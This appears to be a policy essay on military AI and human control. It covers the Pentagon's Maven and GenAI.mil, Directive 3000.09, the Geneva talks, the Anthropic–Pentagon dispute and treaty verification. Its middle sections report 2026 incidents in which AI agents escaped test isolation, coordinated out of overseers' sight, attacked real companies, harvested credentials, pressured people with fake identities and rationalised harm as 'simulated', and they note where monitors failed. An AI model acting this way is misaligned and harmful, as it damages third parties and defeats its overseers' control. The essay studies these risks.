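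Other companies' models have taken over the work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). For unclassified work, the Pentagon has a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which offers Google's Gemini and, since 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok. It is open to three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

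How much harm a model could do depends mostly on what it can access. A chatbot used to edit a memo is not connected to a weapon, so the argument concerns agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves and can operate other software. One official told Vincent that he couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, but a Navy photograph from July shows the platform's staff teaching sailors to build them. Access may differ between units.

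Maven is more worrying because so much military work passes through it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. No public evidence shows that a language model in Maven can fire a weapon without a person's approval. But a model that ranks targets and summarises the evidence for them could leave something out, as in the example of the hidden civilians, and the officer who approves the strike might never find out.

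Military hackers might give a model more freedom, because a cyber operation can take thousands of small steps on other people's computers, and requiring a person to approve each one would make it much slower. The most relevant evidence from 2026 comes from tests of this kind of work.

### What Claude models did in cybersecurity tests

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing hacking exercises, built by an outside company, in which they had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and their instructions didn't define which systems they were allowed to attack. They ran for 10 to 34 hours without their usual safeguards.

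| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
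| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely |

Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later tested that explanation by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, the model wrote more about possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to identify the system as real.

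Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased because it interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic described the willingness to cause harm for a narrow task as reckless, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to hide anything. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents of this behaviour, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour was rare overall because the conditions for it were rare. A model could therefore behave well in 20,000 tasks for an armed force and still usually misbehave in a situation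 that those tasks did not include.

### The OpenAI incident and others

The OpenAI case went further because the models got past their isolation by themselves. In July 2026, during hacking tests, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model found and exploited weaknesses in the software around them to reach the internet. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate, but they left messages for one another in a shared system and divided up the work. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into OpenAI's own research systems.

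The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

Many of the agents' attacks on Hugging Face could not have raised their test scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this.

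Some agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This fits the argument well, because access is useful for almost any objective. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI uncovered the break-ins only after an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message between agents on 12 May. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May. The security staff who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know what it meant.

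Meta and Google have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to a news article republished by US Representative Lieu's office. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The article republished by Lieu's office also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a piece of open-source software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

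OpenAI tightened the isolation of its models after the July incident, but it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the July incident, however, the delay was in noticing the problem, which took weeks.

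### From hacking tests to weapons

These incidents are good evidence for the middle step of the argument, because capable models worked around limits to finish a task, and at OpenAI they did so against the company that ran them. Before 2026, people had to argue for this step mostly from thought experiments like Hamilton's and from small research set-ups.

Some security experts draw more modest conclusions from the incidents. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case shows poor containment more than a new kind of attacker, and that the Anthropic cases do too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting. The models were doing hacking exercises, and the companies had removed many of the models' safeguards.

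Poor isolation largely explains Anthropic's four cases, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all. It explains less about OpenAI, where the agents got through the isolation that was in place. But none of the incidents involved a weapon, and breaking into a web company is very different from launching a missile. A missile crew may have to remove safety pins, turn keys and load the target by hand, and a language model can't do any of that through a network.

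Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Military hackers would give it that instruction, and they would also want fewer safeguards. Axios reported that by February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to work with the Pentagon without the restrictions they place on ordinary users. So among military uses, offensive cyber operations resemble the 2026 tests most closely. Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was a permitted target because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. During an operation against an enemy port, the same kind of assumption could lead a model to attack a company with a similar name in a neutral country.

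A military AI could also be dangerous if it mistook real systems for simulated ones. Armed forces rehearse constantly and design exercises to look real. A model that has planned 500 simulated strikes might treat a real one as another exercise, especially if doing so lets it complete its task. The American training tape of 1979 made a drill look like a real attack, and a biased model could make the opposite error.

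### Fuel, repair and rearming

A model that took control of some weapons would still depend on people to keep them working. Small drones run out of battery in well under an hour. Fighter aircraft need fuel, spare parts and hours of maintenance for every flight, and warships need crews. If soldiers realised that a system was no longer under human control, they could refuse to load its weapons.

This objection is strong against stories in which machines fight a long war against humanity, but much weaker against a single disaster, because loaded weapons need no further help from people. Suppose a depot holds 500 armed drones, and its staff can prepare another 50 an hour. If the software starts launching drones at the wrong targets and the staff stop work after an hour, it can launch at most 550, so nearly all of the danger comes from drones that people had armed before anything went wrong.

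If machines did the loading and nobody could shut them down for a day, the total could reach 1,700. Armies have good reasons to automate loading, since it would keep soldiers out of reach of enemy drones. Ukraine's ground robots already carry supplies to the front, but people still build and repair them and drive most of them. Dependence on people is very high but shrinking.

A system could also get people's help without their knowing it. A soldier who receives a properly formatted order for 200 warheads can't easily tell whether an officer or a program wrote it. Senior Israeli commanders had the same problem with their intelligence reports. The fake identities in the British test show that a model can also try to pressure people when it needs their approval. Checking unusual orders by telephone would often stop such attempts, as long as people still expected unusual orders to be rare.

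Armed forces also come to depend on the software. The Pentagon had planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August 2026 but missed the date because Claude was built into many systems, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (Jeong, 2026). No one has reported that Anthropic's models misbehaved in Maven, so the Pentagon could take its time. In an emergency it could presumably have cut them off at once, but that would have disrupted the work that relied on them. A commander in the middle of a battle might hesitate to cause such disruption when they only suspected that the software was misbehaving.

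### Obedience and testing

Armed forces care about obedience more than almost any other customer does. A weapon that might ignore its commander is useless to them, however capable it is. They also test weapons for years before using them, whereas several of the 2026 incidents involved research models or early versions that the companies never meant to sell.

At a hearing in May, two US appeals court judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The court later upheld the decision and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

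The court was worried about a model that does too little, but the models in the 2026 incidents kept working on a task when they should have stopped. A model can accept every lawful order and still go far beyond it. An armed force that chooses models mainly because they never refuse has not tested whether they stop when they should, and it may be making them less likely to pause when a task starts to look wrong. Nobody has published tests that would show whether it is.

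Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. A model that obeys in all of 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). With 1,000 targets a day, it would fail three times a day on average.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which companies with far more experience of these models than any armed force have struggled to achieve. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. OpenAI had to pause internal use of another model, built to work for long periods, after monitoring revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed (Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*).

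A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. People usually worry that it will behave better in tests. In a small example from the investigation of Mythos 5, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the main incident, however, it behaved badly while writing that everything was simulated. In both cases, its behaviour in a test would be a poor guide to its behaviour in a war.

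Monitoring during use can catch some of what testing misses. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors reliably detect this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning.

### Secrecy and the lack of a military case

Nobody has publicly documented a military AI system that worked around its operators' limits. Armed forces have used language models since at least 2024, including in at least one full-scale war, so the lack of documented cases suggests that such behaviour isn't common in the limited roles these models have had.

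The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that military AI has not seriously acted against its operators if the public would probably have heard about such a case. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious case has already happened, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% if the public would learn of 90% of such cases, but only to about 15% if it would learn of 30%.

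The lower figure seems closer to the truth. The companies had complete records and still overlooked their own incidents for weeks or months. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the January incident, which the company found in August. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts for more. No armed force has announced a similar search. Military networks are classified, and the Pentagon could not establish whether Maven had helped choose the target of one strike in Iraq.

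Secrecy isn't evidence that failures have happened, though, because it would hide a clean record too. We would learn much more than we can from further argument if outside investigators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI let in, helped search Maven's logs for cases in which a model exceeded its instructions.

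## Rules and technical limits meant to keep people in control

Searching Maven's logs could show that a model had exceeded its instructions, but only afterward. Other limits are meant to prevent a loss of control or end it quickly. Engineers build some into the weapon, such as a timer, and governments write others into policy or law. Jamming is the hardest test of these limits because it cuts the weapon off from the people meant to control it.

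### What each limit can do when the link fails

| Limit | Kind of lost control it mainly addresses | Does it work without a radio link? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed types of target | Operational | Yes, if the software recognises targets correctly |
| Limits on area and time | Operational | Time limits do; area limits need reliable navigation |
| Human approval or recall | Operational, misaligned systems | No |
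| Self-deactivation | Operational | Yes, if something triggers it |
| Testing before use | Operational, misaligned systems | Only if the tests included jamming |
| Review after strikes | Nominal control, misaligned systems | Partly, because video and logs may be missing |

Restricting an autonomous weapon to certain types of target works best when civilians own nothing similar. A ship's gun that may fire only at objects approaching faster than sound is unlikely to hit a civilian vehicle. The restriction works less well for lorries, because civilians drive them too. It works worst for people, because a soldier who is surrendering wears the same uniform as one who is fighting.

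Limits on area reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a drone hunts missile launchers in a district with 20 civilian lorries per square kilometre, and its software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If the drone examines every lorry in 25 square kilometres, it has a 39% chance of misidentifying at least one. In one square kilometre, the chance is 2%. A time limit also helps, because the planners' knowledge of the area goes out of date. The drone can keep to a time limit using its own clock, but if it relies on satellite navigation, it can leave its area without detecting the error when an enemy jams or imitates the signal.

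A person who approves each attack or can recall the weapon can catch mistakes that its designers did not foresee. But the designers have to choose what the weapon does when it loses contact with that person. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a cheap jammer. Suppose an army launches 100 drones that each have a 75% chance of hitting their target, and jamming cuts contact with 80 of them. The army can expect 15 hits if those 80 abandon the attack and 75 if they continue.

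Terminal guidance is a compromise in which a person chooses the target but nobody can call off the attack in the last half-minute. Designers can make the drone abort if it loses sight of that target, rather than look for another.

Requiring a person to approve each attack can leave people in control in name only if one officer has to approve hundreds. A minimum time for each decision would address this more directly. A misaligned system might interfere with a recall order that passes through its own software, so the off switch should be a separate circuit that the system can't reach.

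The law on mines already sets a numerical standard for self-deactivation. Under rules that governments adopted in 1996, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Drones could have similar timers, but a timer would switch a drone off only after a set period, not in response to an error such as classifying a bus as a launcher.

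As described earlier, testing can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of. Test results may also no longer apply after a software update.

Reviews after strikes come too late for the first victims but can prevent later deaths. They are also one of the few ways to detect human control that exists only on paper, for example when records show that an officer approved 200 targets in an hour. An attack drone without a communications link destroys its records when it explodes, but an armed force could at least keep a copy of the drone's software and instructions so that investigators could rerun them in a simulator.

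### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a version from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must be tested against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

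Under the directive, a weapon that loses radio contact but stays within its limits may go on selecting targets if officials approved it for such use. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, if the systems target objects and not people.

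Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Partly for that reason, Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Outsiders also can't judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, 2023).

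The directive mostly addresses operational losses of control. It excludes autonomous cyber operations, the military work that most resembles the 2026 incidents with misaligned models. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which seems to leave out decision-support software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and attack targets by itself, including software that directs many drones from a headquarters. That would close part of the gap but still not cover a program that only recommends targets to an officer with 20 seconds to decide.

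In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a new version.

Congress may write some of the limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require a way for people to intervene or stop a weapon, manual control as a backup, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, much as airlines do. The draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds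 the same year. The House version is less specific, and it is unclear which requirements will be in the final law.

### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to agree to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants governments to allow only targets that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

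The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than the ban on unpredictable weapons. It would have covered the reported test near Bakhmut, in which drones hunted soldiers, but not the piloted drones that killed civilians in Kherson. The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold for unpredictability, and governments have not agreed on one. Nobody can predict exactly what machine-learned software will do with every image, but an army may know quite accurately that it is wrong 1% of the time. The ICRC's fear is much closer to a rare flaw that makes a whole fleet fail together, which is the kind ordinary tests are least likely to reveal.

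Armies will probably find the supervision requirement the hardest to accept, because a drone that searches for targets beyond a jammer can't meet it. The proposal wouldn't restrict systems like Lavender, since a person formally approved the attacks.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules, which may not be binding. The convention is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

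A large majority wanted a binding treaty. In October, 50 countries led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's reporting. The United States largely preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with the existing law of war. Russia opposed any negotiations, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to them.

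According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the conference, under the draft at about 2 a.m. on the final night, countries would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The final decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding.

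Accounts differ on how much the United States was responsible for the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. Løvold reports that the United States helped to weaken the text earlier in the week but that the objections on the last night came from Russia, which is consistent with both accounts.

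Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Others did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty can change what its members buy and stigmatize a weapon, but it doesn't bind the countries most likely to use that weapon. Members can also leave. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five countries bordering Russia decided to withdraw from the mine treaty.

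### Responsibility when nobody chose the victim

A pilot who deliberately fires at a bus full of civilians commits a war crime, but it is less clear who, if anyone, commits one when a commander sends a drone to find fuel tanks and it kills people sheltering beside a building, as happened in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators there chose a category of target rather than a victim, whereas international criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack. If jamming has also cut the drone's link to its operators, nobody can establish afterwards what it detected. He warns that a commander whose weapon kills in an unforeseeable way is unlikely to be prosecuted, and that the draft rules discussed in Geneva gave no responsibility to the companies that build the software.

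The American law scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that existing law already holds commanders responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon, including the precautions taken before launch. A gunner who shells a town without regard for civilians can commit a crime even without seeing the victims. The same should be true of a commander who releases a drone in a crowded street knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians.

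Schmitt's reply is convincing when the commander knew the risk. A commander who launches 1,000 drones with a known error rate of 1% can't claim that ten wrong attacks were unexpected. Courts disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough to convict for every war crime, but the same uncertainty applies to artillery and bombing.

His reply is less complete when everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. Suppose the developers tested the software properly, officials approved it, and the commander stayed within the limits, but a flaw nobody foresaw sent the drone into a clinic. Probably no individual has committed a crime. The same can happen with human errors. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

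States can be responsible for breaking the law of war even when no individual is guilty, so governments could agree to compensate victims without proof of anyone's intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states and liability for companies. Both would work better with records of what a weapon did, because courts cannot recreate missing records later.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

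Companies can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

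Amodei said publicly in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests later added support for his point about reliability.

The Pentagon's reason was that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. CSIS similarly thinks the military should own the software that coordinates drones, so that a chief executive's decisions can't affect it.

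The two sides disagree mainly about whether the law is enough. Neither international law nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" leaves the decision mostly to the Pentagon's own reviews. Anthropic's condition was stricter, but Anthropic, as a private company, could drop it at any time. The Pentagon could have addressed the objection to private control by buying from another company. It went considerably further by also excluding Claude from its contractors' work.

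On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. Anthropic was weighing its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August a judge had blocked a separate designation, which rested on different legal grounds.

One company's refusal made the question public but did little to limit what the US military can do with AI, since other companies' models have already replaced Claude at the Pentagon. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum from June also bars companies from disabling models that the military already uses. The ban prevents a supplier from interrupting an operation, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the Pentagon to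 switch the model off.

### Whether countries can afford restraint

Armed forces face a similar problem with their rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the argument that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine.

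A simple game illustrates the pressure on two countries that must each choose whether to keep people in control of every attack or field autonomous weapons. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second. The numbers are invented.

| | B keeps people in control | B fields autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in control** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A fields autonomous weapons** | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

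A does better by fielding the weapons whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −4 if B fields them too. The same is true for B, so both countries field them and get −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a strong argument for a treaty that binds both sides.

But the table assumes that the weapons work. If they also hit their owner's troops, start unwanted fights or waste ammunition, each country that fields them pays an additional cost:

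| Cost of accidents | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B fields them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field them (2 against 0) | Field them (−1 against −4) |
| 2.5 | Hold back (0 against −0.5) | Field them (−3.5 against −4) |
| 4 | Hold back (0 against −2) | Hold back (−4 against −5) |

When using a weapon would do a country enough harm, restraint is in its own interest even if its rival shows none. During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army put its Patriot missile batteries on standby after one shot down a British jet. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops. He added that an accident might lead an ally to close its bases to US forces, which would give enemies a reason to provoke such an accident.

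Self-interest protects some people much better than others, though. If a faulty drone attacks a market in an enemy city, its owner suffers little unless other countries impose sanctions or prosecute someone. In the table, the accident cost would be close to zero for an army that sends drones deep into enemy territory and doesn't care about the civilians there. Jamming also weakens an army's reason to keep people in control, because it reduces what piloted drones can do. As the weapons become more reliable, they cause fewer accidents, so the selfish reason for restraint weakens further.

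Armed forces also have more options than the model's single choice of whether to field autonomous weapons. They can test the weapons in exercises, as CSIS recommends, without using them in crowded places. They can field guns that shoot down missiles but not drones that hunt people. Ukraine officially keeps people in control of attacks even though Russia has probably used fully autonomous drones, so a rival's decision doesn't by itself determine what a country does.

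When the loss from accidents is 2.5, country A does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that country B will field the weapons is below 50%. Two countries could then both prefer restraint and still abandon it because neither can check on the other.

### Checking a limit that exists only in software

Compliance is difficult to check because a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't can look identical. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already act autonomously, and only the military's own doctrine keeps them semi-autonomous. Inspecting the outside of such a weapon doesn't reveal which mode its crew will use in a war.

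A treaty could let inspectors read the software on a random sample of drones. If 5% of a country's large fleet carried forbidden software, checking 60 drones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But the country could install permitted software before the inspection and replace it the next day. It would also have good military reasons to refuse inspections, because anyone who can read the code can learn how to deceive the drone.

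Inspectors could instead ask for a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anyone alters it. They could then confirm, without reading the software, that the drones still carry an approved version. This would help only if the inspectors could trust the computer that produced the fingerprint and could return without warning. A matching fingerprint also wouldn't show whether the approved version behaves safely.

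Physical limits are easier to check. Inspectors can measure a battery, count the missiles on a reusable drone or see whether it has a radio. Anyone who captures a weapon can check the same things without permission. Ukrainian specialists, for example, found that later Russian V2U drones no longer contained modems. A missing radio is good evidence that nobody could have recalled the drone, but finding a radio is much weaker evidence that somebody could have, since the software may ignore it.

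Governments could start with limits that rivals can check using physical evidence, such as a maximum flight time for weapons that search for their own targets. A rule that a person must approve each attack is closer to what the ICRC and many governments want, but rivals would have to take compliance mostly on trust. Sealed records of approvals would make cheating riskier, but only if the attacking country agreed to hand them over to outside investigators after a disputed strike.
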